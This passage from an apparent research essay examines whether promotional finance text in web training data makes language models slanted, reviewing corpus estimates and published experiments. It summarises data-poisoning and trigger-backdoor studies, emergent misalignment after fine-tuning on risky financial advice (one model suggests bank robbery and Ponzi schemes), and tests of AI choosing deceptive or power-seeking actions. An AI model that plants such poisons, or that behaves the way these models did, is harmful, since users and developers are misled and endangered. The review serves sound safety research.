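Topic and format are only roughly independent, and the link between them could push the estimate in either direction. Wettig and colleagues measured how strongly each topic T goes with each format F using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

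NPMI(T; F) = log[p(T, F) / (p(T) p(F))] / log[1 / p(T, F)]

Here p(T) and p(F) are the shares of the topic and the format, and p(T, F) is the share of text that has both. A value of 0 means the two are independent, and 1 means they always occur together. Most pairs scored close to 0. A separate measure of the overlap between topics and formats across the whole corpus, also on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.10.

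A modest link would still change the result noticeably. Solving the formula for the overlap gives:

p(T, F) = [p(T) p(F)]^(1 / (1 + NPMI))

If we treat the four promotional formats as one category, an NPMI of 0.1 between finance and that category would put the overlap before quality filtering at 2.2% instead of 1.5%, while an NPMI of −0.1 would put it just under 1%.

Quality filtering weakens the assumption. A classifier scores whole pages, so within the finance topic it may remove sales pages and keep explanations of compound interest. The true share after filtering would then be lower than 0.37% or 0.47%.

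### Could someone count it directly?

Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus, so anyone can count the finance pages in each format directly, without assuming that topic and format are independent. WebOrganizer has no label for crypto or investments, but a researcher could search the finance pages for words such as "presale" or use a language model to divide them into finer groups.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which covers 24 trillion tokens, classifies documents by more detailed subjects. It gives each document a three-digit subject code meant to be compatible with the Dewey Decimal system, in which 332 is financial economics, including investment. The code doesn't indicate a document's purpose, so a textbook on bonds and a pitch for a bond fund could share it.

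The most suitable labels come from Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*. They trained small language models to describe documents by 18 properties and released labels for just over three billion documents. One property is commercial bias, rated on a five-level scale. Others record the business sector, including financial services, and the type of content, including press releases. A count could therefore start with financial pages rated high for commercial bias. Crypto has no sector of its own, but a researcher could search the one-sentence description in each record for coin names.

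Idahl and colleagues' case studies include an audit of Nemotron-CC, a collection that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl and divided into five quality tiers. The audit covered 10,000 documents from each tier and found pages that were heavily commercial or pure marketing even in the "high" tier. This is direct evidence that promotion can pass a modern quality classifier, but the audit isn't specific to finance, and the case studies don't count how much finance promotion survives into training data.

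An English count is difficult because most of the released labels cover other languages, and the English web pages come only from Nemotron-CC's high-quality part, about 156 million documents. The labels may also be wrong in places. Idahl and colleagues checked them against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than people, so the check could miss errors that Gemini and the labeling model both make.

Still, a new count would take little computing time. The largest of the labelling models needs about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to label a million documents. If 0.4% of a random million pages were finance promotion, the sample would contain about 4,000 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 3% of its true value if the labels were correct. Labelling errors would probably affect the estimate far more than sample size would. Labelling samples taken before and after each filter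 would also show how much finance promotion it removes.

### What the laboratories disclose

All these shares describe open research collections. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish enough for anyone to repeat the calculation on their data. Parmar and colleagues complained in 2024 that the developers of most leading models hadn't explained how they turned raw sources into a training set.

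Developers now disclose less than they used to about how they remove harmful content from training data, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026). The paper reviewed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a removal method for ten models or model families, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Recent reports that did mention one often described it only in generic terms. The review looked mainly at toxic and biased content, and its newest models date from about the end of 2024, so it can't show what companies now do about advertising.

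Two more recent open models have far more detailed documentation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI sorted its web text into 480 groups, using 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. The developers can raise or lower the share of each group. Because they did not sort by format, they could use these groups to reduce finance as a whole but not to single out finance product pages.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, lists how much English web text remained after each stage of filtering. The company had 100.8 trillion tokens after removing exact copies, 47.0 trillion after removing near-duplicates, 14.9 trillion after applying heuristic rules, and 6.7 trillion after applying a quality classifier. The final training run used 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text because the company repeated the better pages. If finance promotion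 made up 0.37% to 0.47% of that, as in the WebOrganizer estimate, Beam would have trained on 31 to 39 billion tokens of it.

That estimate only indicates scale, because Reflection rejected both of the classifiers behind it. Reflection tested them on a small set of pages that people had marked as clearly good or bad. The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. DCLM-fasttext scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu 0.52, against 0.91 for Reflection's own classifier. Reflection chose the test pages and also set its classifier's criteria for a good page, which probably helped that classifier's score. Even so, the result suggests that filters in current use may keep quite different pages from those kept by the two filters that Wettig and colleagues measured.

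Developers could also loosen their filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a common set of heuristic rules, modelled on an earlier collection called RefinedWeb, leaves only 13% of the raw data. It also found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. A developer running short of data might reasonably filter less, which would let more promotion reach the model. The finding concerns general performance, though, and a model can do well on general tests while giving slanted answers about money.

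## Why might reading promotion change what a model asserts?

A base model learns to predict what a page will say next, whether or not the page is right. Training lowers the model's cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 90 of every 100 pages about a certain coin say it will rise, and the other ten say it will fall. A model that gives "rise" a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. A model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.33, the lowest possible on these pages. If the coin has an even chance of rising, the first model is the better forecaster, but training will push it toward the second model's probabilities.

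The same holds for any context. If q is the distribution of continuations in the corpus and p is the model's prediction, the expected loss is:

E[−log p] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) depends only on the corpus. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction p is from the corpus distribution q, and it is zero only when p equals q. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the corpus's conditional distribution. It would be badly overconfident about the coin itself even though it would be perfectly calibrated about the text of pages, where "rise" would follow 90% of the time when it gave "rise" a 90% probability.

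Real models don't always split their predictions in proportion to the pages in their training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would give each version half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. Smaller models didn't prefer the correct solution. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution half the probability or slightly less.

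Training in this experiment filtered out some scattered mistakes but generally not shared ones. Krestnikov found one exception, a false rule that spoiled only the first step of a calculation. Promoters' errors look more like the shared kind, since nearly all of them favor buying. The comparison is loose because the experiment used small models learning school mathematics, where a wrong answer is unambiguously wrong.

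### A mixture of sources

Web text comes from many kinds of author, and a good predictor has to guess which kind it is reading. The probability of a claim can be written as a sum over source types s:

p(claim | context) = Σ p(s | context) × p(claim | s)

The first factor is how likely each type of source is, given the words so far. The second is how often that type of source makes the claim. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the words so far matter only through what they reveal about the source.

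Suppose promoters call a certain token a good investment with probability 0.9, and independent writers do so with probability 0.1. If the context implies a 0.8 probability that the writer is a promoter, the model asserts the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the context implies a probability of only 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the wording of the question.

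Bayes' rule shows where the 0.8 and the 0.1 could come from. Suppose half the pages about the token are promotional, and "next 100x gem" appears in 8% of those and 2% of the others. A page with that phrase is then promotional with probability 0.8. If "audited accounts" appears in 1% of promotional pages and 9% of the others, a page with that phrase is promotional with probability 0.1. A user who has picked up a promoter's vocabulary would therefore tend to get a promotional answer. This would look like sycophancy, although the model would only be inferring what sort of page it was continuing.

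The amount of promotion matters too. If the odds of a promoter rose by 77%, as in the earlier example of news sites that block crawlers, one answer would rise from 0.74 to 0.80 and the other from 0.18 to 0.23.

Reading more promotion could change a model's answers in three ways:

- Repetition could make the model more likely to assert particular claims. The effect should then be limited to promoted products and closely related subjects, and it should appear however the user words the question.
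- The model could learn a promoter's voice, which some prompts call up. Answers should then vary with the wording, and the slant should extend to products that no promoter has ever mentioned.
- The model could learn which sources are reliable and discount the rest. Extra promotion should then do little harm, as long as the model can recognise it.

These accounts are compatible, and a single model could show all three effects.

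### Repetition

Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true after hearing it several times, even when it contradicts what they know. They call this the illusory truth effect. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, looked for a similar effect in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models further on true and false statements about 52 subjects, written in styles from social media posts to academic prose. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5% to 9% of questions. The figure was 27% to 33% when half were false, and over 55% when at least 90% were.

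The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched answers without becoming less decisive. That would be bad for calibration, because a user would see no sign of doubt. The doses in this experiment are not comparable with promotion's share of a whole web collection, because the extra training contained only these statements. For an obscure token, though, promotion's share of the pages about that token may be more relevant, and it could be very high.

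Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give a rough idea of how many documents it takes to make a model assert a false claim. For each claim they tested, they had a language model write varied documents that assumed it was true. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically began to assert a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. It also used many of the claims in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept asserting them through a four-turn argument with another model.

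Plausible claims were easier to implant than claims that contradicted basic science. Promoters' claims about a presale token would be easy to implant, because the model has probably read nothing that contradicts them. For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could also make up for using many fewer documents by training on them repeatedly. Copies of a press release that deduplication missed might therefore influence the model nearly as much as new articles.

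Varied wording matters more when a model has to apply what it has read. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested out-of-context learning, in which a model uses a fact from its training that the prompt doesn't contain. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked it to respond as each chatbot would. After training on many copies of one sentence per chatbot, GPT-3 succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With many phrasings of each description, it reached 17%. Affiliates who write a separate page for every search phrase may therefore influence a model more than a wire that distributes one text to 100 sites.

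A few campaigns might reach the thousands of documents that Slocum and colleagues needed, but most probably don't. Chainstory's press releases, for example, were spread over many projects. Slocum and colleagues' false documents also made up half the text in a short final round of training, while promotional pages are scattered through trillions of tokens. The general message that some coin is worth buying now appears on enough pages, but it is less specific than a claim about a baking temperature.

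Repetition within a prompt can also influence a model's judgments, without any training. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes an experiment by Griffin and colleagues in which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rated statements as more truthful when they were repeated. It is unclear how far this applies to newer models. If they show the same effect, a chatbot that retrieves five copies of a press release could be influenced by them even if none was in its training data.

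### A promoter's voice

The idea that a model learns voices comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). The paper suggests that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model can use these to group the sources into a "persona" and infer from a prompt whether a truthful or untruthful persona is likely to be speaking. Promoters are natural candidates for such a group because their pages share vocabulary, format and purpose.

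Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers instead reduced the figure to 10%. The model could not have learned the answers to the test questions from this training, so fine-tuning had changed something more general than its knowledge of particular answers.

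Truthfulness also improved when the researchers held out whole categories, including one that combined finance and economics with other specialised subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions was probably not the reason. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and, as the researchers acknowledge, "no" is often the right answer.

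Their second experiment tested whether the structure of the training data matters. They trained small models from scratch on equations from four invented authors. Each author used either the true meaning of an operator or a false one, such as subtraction for an operator that truly meant addition. In one version of the data, two authors were truthful about nearly every operator and the other two about almost none. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers could predict from a model's internal activity whether its next answer would be true, and their predictions were much more accurate in the first version, where the truthful authors formed a group.

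A single financial source can mix accurate and slanted claims. A comparison site, for example, may be accurate about fees but slanted about which exchange is best. The wording of its fee table would suggest a reliable author, and the model might then treat the recommendation below it as reliable too.

A belief that depends on the prompt may also be easier to change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact with a model trained to write in line with whatever facts its prompt lists. The beliefs set by the prompt were stronger than ordinary prompting could produce, but they weakened more easily than the beliefs learned from documents when someone argued against them over several turns.

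An auditor could use this difference by objecting when a chatbot recommends a token. If the chatbot backs down at the first objection, the user's wording may have led it to imitate a promoter. If it keeps defending the token, repeated claims in training are a more likely cause. The auditor would also have to object to some true statements, because a sycophantic model would back down from those too.

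### Learning which sources to trust

The third account is the most optimistic and has some experimental support. In another part of *Taken out of context*, researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that disagreed about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unattributed description that matched one of the two sources. When these unattributed descriptions matched TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. When they matched it 90% or 100% of the time, the figure was at least 98%.

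Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, went further and asked whether past reliability changes how much a model learns from new text. They fine-tuned a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model read questions and answers about famous people under random aliases, along with definitions that said who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.
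2. The model then read definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. Some had the first string and some had the second, and all of them were correct.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable string. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the strings differently, so the first stage had changed how it learned. The difference was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, and it also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and T5. The researchers suspect that ordinary training favours updates that help with several examples at once, but they don't have a full explanation. At a higher level, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source is reliable because that would explain the rest of its training data.

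In one variation, which resembles a sponsored article on a newspaper's site, the reliable string was right 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with that string more than true definitions with the unreliable string. If the same happens on the web, advertisers who buy space on a trusted domain also get some of its credibility with the model.

A model can also learn to judge the reliability of text too broadly. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), researchers trained networks on a simple prediction task in which the prompt included a hint about the answer. The networks gave the hint about as much weight as its average reliability in training justified. They did this even when its reliability later changed, because nothing in the hint revealed the change. Similarly, a model that had learned to distrust pages titled "best crypto to buy" might also discount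 an honest news report with that headline.

### Does this happen with real web pages?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and the evidence from more realistic text is mixed. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented, or missing. This made no clear difference to how strongly the model came to assert the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the documents' effect on some tests. The effect depended most on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

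Both results can be right. In the toy experiments, the training data contained plenty of evidence that one source was wrong, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents never contradicted each other. A promoted token may be closer to the second case, with many promotional pages that agree and few independent ones.

Language models also struggled to tell more trustworthy sources from less trustworthy ones in *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures their media literacy. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which mixes documents together without saying where they came from, so a model has to rely mostly on superficial features of style. A professionally written advertisement for a broker can have the same style as financial journalism.

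Labeling useful text can help a model learn from it when the rest is junk. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times during training. The other seven-eighths was "junk" about so many people that each appeared less than once on average. The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When a special token preceded every useful biography, as a domain name might precede a web page, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures per person in the useful text, there was no reduction.

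The junk biographies were as true as the others, so the models had learned to pick out text worth memorising rather than honest text. Junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no damage. By analogy, a thousand articles promoting the same exchange would take up little of a model's capacity, while pages full of unique presale prices and wallet addresses would take up more.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that large models can cope with a lot of meaningless text. The researchers added documents with shuffled words to a pool of web pages until only about 10% of the documents were intact. Given enough training, this improved the larger models' predictions. But the result may not apply to promotional content, because a coherent sales pitch makes claims and shuffled words don't.

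Experiments with real web pages show that labels can change how efficiently a model learns. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the domain name before each page for the first 90% of training. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model given detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. These gains in general performance needn't make a model more honest. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short context. In the mixture formula, that would make p(s | context) less accurate for a short question without a label.

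A model can't check the market, so even one that was good at judging reliability would have to rely on whether a claim agrees with other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread misconceptions could mislead such a model by seeming to support one another. If promoters wrote most of the pages about a token, those pages would mostly agree with one another, and an independent critic could look unreliable.

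### Can post-training choose the voice?

Post-training may make much of this irrelevant. It could change only p(s | context) in the mixture formula, leaving every p(claim | s) as it was, so that the assistant answers as a careful adviser even when the user writes like a promoter. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning seems to have worked roughly like this, and one-fifth of TruthfulQA was enough for the full improvement. The brand experiment by Graf and colleagues also suggests that post-training can have this effect, since clean instruction training removed most of the planted preference.

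However, changing a model's voice can't supply missing facts. If every page about a token repeats its promoters' account of the team, the technology and the demand, a model answering as a careful adviser can add warnings but has no other account to draw on. Post-training could also accidentally make the assistant more like a promoter if developers' raters prefer confident, enthusiastic answers.

There is also some evidence that post-training is shallow. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back toward what they learned in pretraining. They compare the two sets of training data to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring more, and in their theory the smaller dataset is the weaker spring:

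|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in how well the model fits each. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, further fine-tuning would disturb the fit to the post-training data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

Their first test used versions of a model saved at successive points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets, though in one case the difference was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss may be partly because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

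The second test is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive examples lost their positive tone fastest before the decline levelled off. A similar test with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

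The rebound followed new training on examples chosen to oppose the earlier ones. Asking a question doesn't normally change a model's weights, so these results don't show that an ordinary chatbot drifts back toward its pretraining data while people use it. Ji and colleagues also say they haven't tested elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and that their theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed. None of their tests concerned financial advice.

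The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a finished model again. For example, a broker might train an open model on its own customer conversations and weaken the cautious behavior that the original developer added. Graf and colleagues' models would be good for testing this because the size of the planted preference is known. Researchers could fine-tune them on a small amount of neutral text and measure whether the preference for the promoted brand comes back.

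## What happens when slanted or false text is deliberately added to training?

Researchers have added slanted or false text to training, including brand comparisons, false facts, stories about misbehaving AI and risky financial advice. The added text usually changed the model, but how much of the change survived post-training varied widely. Nobody appears to have trained matched models with and without promotional finance text.

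### Planting a brand preference

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the effect of advertising. Poisoning means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with planted text making up 0.1% of the total. They then turned the models into chatbots, first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two replies.

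In one arm of the study, the researchers tried to make the models favour one side of 100 comparisons, half between rival products and half about facts. They planted short dialogues in the training data, such as one in which a user asks whether Citroën or Renault offers better roadside assistance and the assistant answers that Citroën does. The researchers picked the winning product at random, but for facts they always chose the false answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. For each comparison, they used 40 differently worded questions in training and another ten for testing.

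The researchers counted how often a model gave a higher probability to the planted answer than to the opposite one. After both steps of post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the size of this effect only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the net change affected at most a quarter of the comparisons.

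This was a lot of planted text for each claim. If all 100 comparisons shared the 100 million planted tokens equally, each had about a million. At perhaps 50 tokens per dialogue, that would be about 20,000 dialogues per comparison. Slocum and colleagues needed only 2,000 to 10,000 documents to make a finished model assert a false claim, although their documents were longer and came at the end of training.

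The false facts are relevant to finance because ordinary web text contradicts them. The planted dialogues had an effect even though many pages call Everest the world's highest mountain. But few pages compare Everest with Mont Blanc, so the training data probably contained little text that directly contradicted the dialogues on that exact question. The test questions also covered the same 100 comparisons as the planted text, so the results can't show whether a model that had learned to prefer HP printers also became more promotional about cameras or shares.

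Zhang and colleagues failed to plant a more complicated behaviour, complying with harmful requests. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the models didn't learn to answer such requests coherently, even before safety training. A habit of overselling investments may also be harder to plant than a preference between two names.

### Why a trigger needs so few documents

The failed attempt used a trigger, a string of characters meant to switch on a planted behaviour. Another arm of the same study used the trigger to make models write gibberish, and this worked far better. After post-training, some of the models wrote gibberish in nearly every reply when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The planted text needed to make up only 0.001% of the training text to produce this behaviour.

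Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether larger models need more planted text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger came before gibberish. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were enough to make the trigger work at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

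This result doesn't mean that 250 articles could make a model recommend a particular exchange. A trigger has no competition, because the clean text never contains it. Suppose n planted documents and m ordinary ones share a context, and only the planted ones continue it in the planted way. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data will then give the planted continuation a probability of:

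n / (n + m)

For a trigger, m is zero, so the result is 1 regardless of how large the rest of the collection is. For a question such as "which crypto exchange is best?", m could be large. With 250 planted articles and 9,750 others, the probability is 2.5%. If the collection grows twentyfold and the number of planted articles stays the same, the probability falls to 0.13%.

An obscure coin falls between these cases. If 250 promotional pages and 50 independent ones discuss it, the same formula gives 83%, and adding trillions of tokens about other subjects won't change that. The coin's name then works almost like a trigger. Most questions about money don't contain such a name, so a general slant toward buying would have to compete with everything else about investing in the training data.

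Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. They also left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

### Does the amount or the share matter?

Graf and colleagues reused three of the product pairs from the Zhang study in their brand experiment, with a separate set of models for each pair. Every model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share of promotion, larger models saw more promotional text. This allows comparisons between models trained on similar amounts of promotion at very different shares. The table gives shifts in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, and token counts calculated from the model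 sizes and shares.

| Promotional tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of training text | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
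| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Before post-training, the first and third pairs of rows match closely, even though promotion's share of the text differs by a factor of ten. The middle pair matches less well. Overall, the amount of promotion predicts the shift better than its share does, as with triggers. This is probably because ordinary web text seldom compares Citroën with Renault, so a larger collection adds little text that would counter the promotion.

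After post-training, the larger model in each pair kept much less of the shift. The remaining two or three points could easily be noise, because the test had only 20 questions for each pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between model size and planted preferences, which persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement. If so, whether a planted preference survives depends on how the model is post-trained, and companies rarely publish those details in full.

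The format of the planted text also mattered. The table covers dialogues labelled "User" and "Assistant", which resemble the conversations used in post-training. Graf and colleagues also tried the same kind of text without labels, which is closer to an ordinary web page. Before post-training, the unlabelled text worked about as well as the dialogues at the 0.1% dose, shifting the largest model by 18.2 points. After post-training, a shift of 9.0 points remained in the smallest model, but only 0.1 remained in the 709-million-parameter model, and the largest ended slightly below its clean counterpart. All the planted text in the Zhang study was in chat format, so its results may overstate the effect of web pages.

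The same paper introduced HalfLife, the method behind the earlier estimate that planted comments would survive on about 0.13% of crawled pages. That estimate depends on one developer's filters, so it could differ for another developer's pipeline. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments.

HalfLife's basic estimate leaves out a newer step, in which developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The researchers tested this separately by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. After paraphrasing, 1.2% of the planted gibberish survived, compared with 65.3% of the brand claims. Rewriting might likewise remove the exclamation marks from finance promotion but keep the recommendation. The encyclopedic style could also make the page harder for the model being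 trained to recognise as an advertisement.

### Text about how AI behaves

The brand experiments planted narrow preferences in models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested for a change in general disposition, namely whether pretraining on text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power makes a model more likely to choose such actions itself.

They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. The versions differed in what they read about AI:

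- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, and other web text replaced it.
- A third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of its training tokens.
- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well under pressure.

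Each test question put the model in a scenario as an AI assistant and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning harmful or against its developers' intentions. The first set of questions covered the same scenarios as the synthetic documents. A second set came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

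| Model | Matched scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The text about bad behaviour raised the rate of misbehaviour by only six points on the matched scenarios and not at all on the new ones. A model choosing at random would misbehave 50% of the time, so even a rate of 51% isn't evidence of a preference for misbehaving. The text about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios the text had not described.

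All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good behaviour. The model trained on text about bad behaviour did slightly better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. This fits the idea that a model can learn to recognise and discount unreliable text.

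Timing could change the result. When the researchers added the text about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining, it did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Good behaviour could also be taught late. The rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 15.2% when the researchers added documents about good behaviour only in the final 1% of pretraining, compared with 13.2% when they included them throughout. Promotional pages may therefore do more harm in a late training stage than in the main web collection, though developers choose late-stage data more carefully.

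This is the closest published design to an experiment on finance promotion, because it changes one kind of text, keeps the rest nearly constant and measures the effect after post-training. An important difference is that the synthetic documents described how an AI assistant acts, and the test then asked the model to act as one, whereas a page praising a coin doesn't describe how an AI assistant should behave. The researchers also ran each version only once. Their post-training data focused on misuse and toxic content rather than the risks in the test, so better-targeted post-training might have left smaller differences between the versions.

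### Fine-tuning on risky financial advice

Studies of emergent misalignment have used text about money. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training the model to write insecure code. In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that bad advice could also cause it, using datasets on finance, medicine and extreme sports.

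*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, with 6,000 financial questions. Each question appears in two versions, a plain one and one in which the user says they are willing to take big risks for higher returns. The answers are subtly reckless, such as suggestions to put emergency savings into volatile assets or borrow to speculate. After training a model on the dataset, researchers ask it open-ended questions on other subjects. Another language model scores its answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and a score below 30 counts as misaligned.

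In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. This is the most direct evidence that training on bad financial text can make a model less honest in general, but the dataset consisted entirely of bad advice written in a chatbot's voice.

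Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar pattern in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including personal finance. All eight sets caused broad misalignment to a similar degree, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

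Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, which matters because promotional text is usually plausible. But Wang and colleagues saw much less broad misalignment when they fine-tuned on human-written text. It appeared only if the training had made the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned to begin with. Most promotional pages in existing crawls are probably closer to that human-written text than to 6,000 deliberately wrong answers.

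The researchers also looked inside the model for patterns of activity that became stronger after the bad training. The most influential, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in web text. Several others related to sarcasm. This supports the idea that a model learns voices in pretraining and that later training can make one more prominent. None of the ten strongest patterns was a salesperson's voice, although one related to understatement was more active after training on subtly wrong advice. Promoters may use similar understatement when they play down risks.

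### How broad and how reliable is the effect?

A single misalignment rate reveals little about honesty, because it combines very different faults. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination (stating false things as fact). They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, one of which was the OpenAI team's obviously wrong financial advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated:

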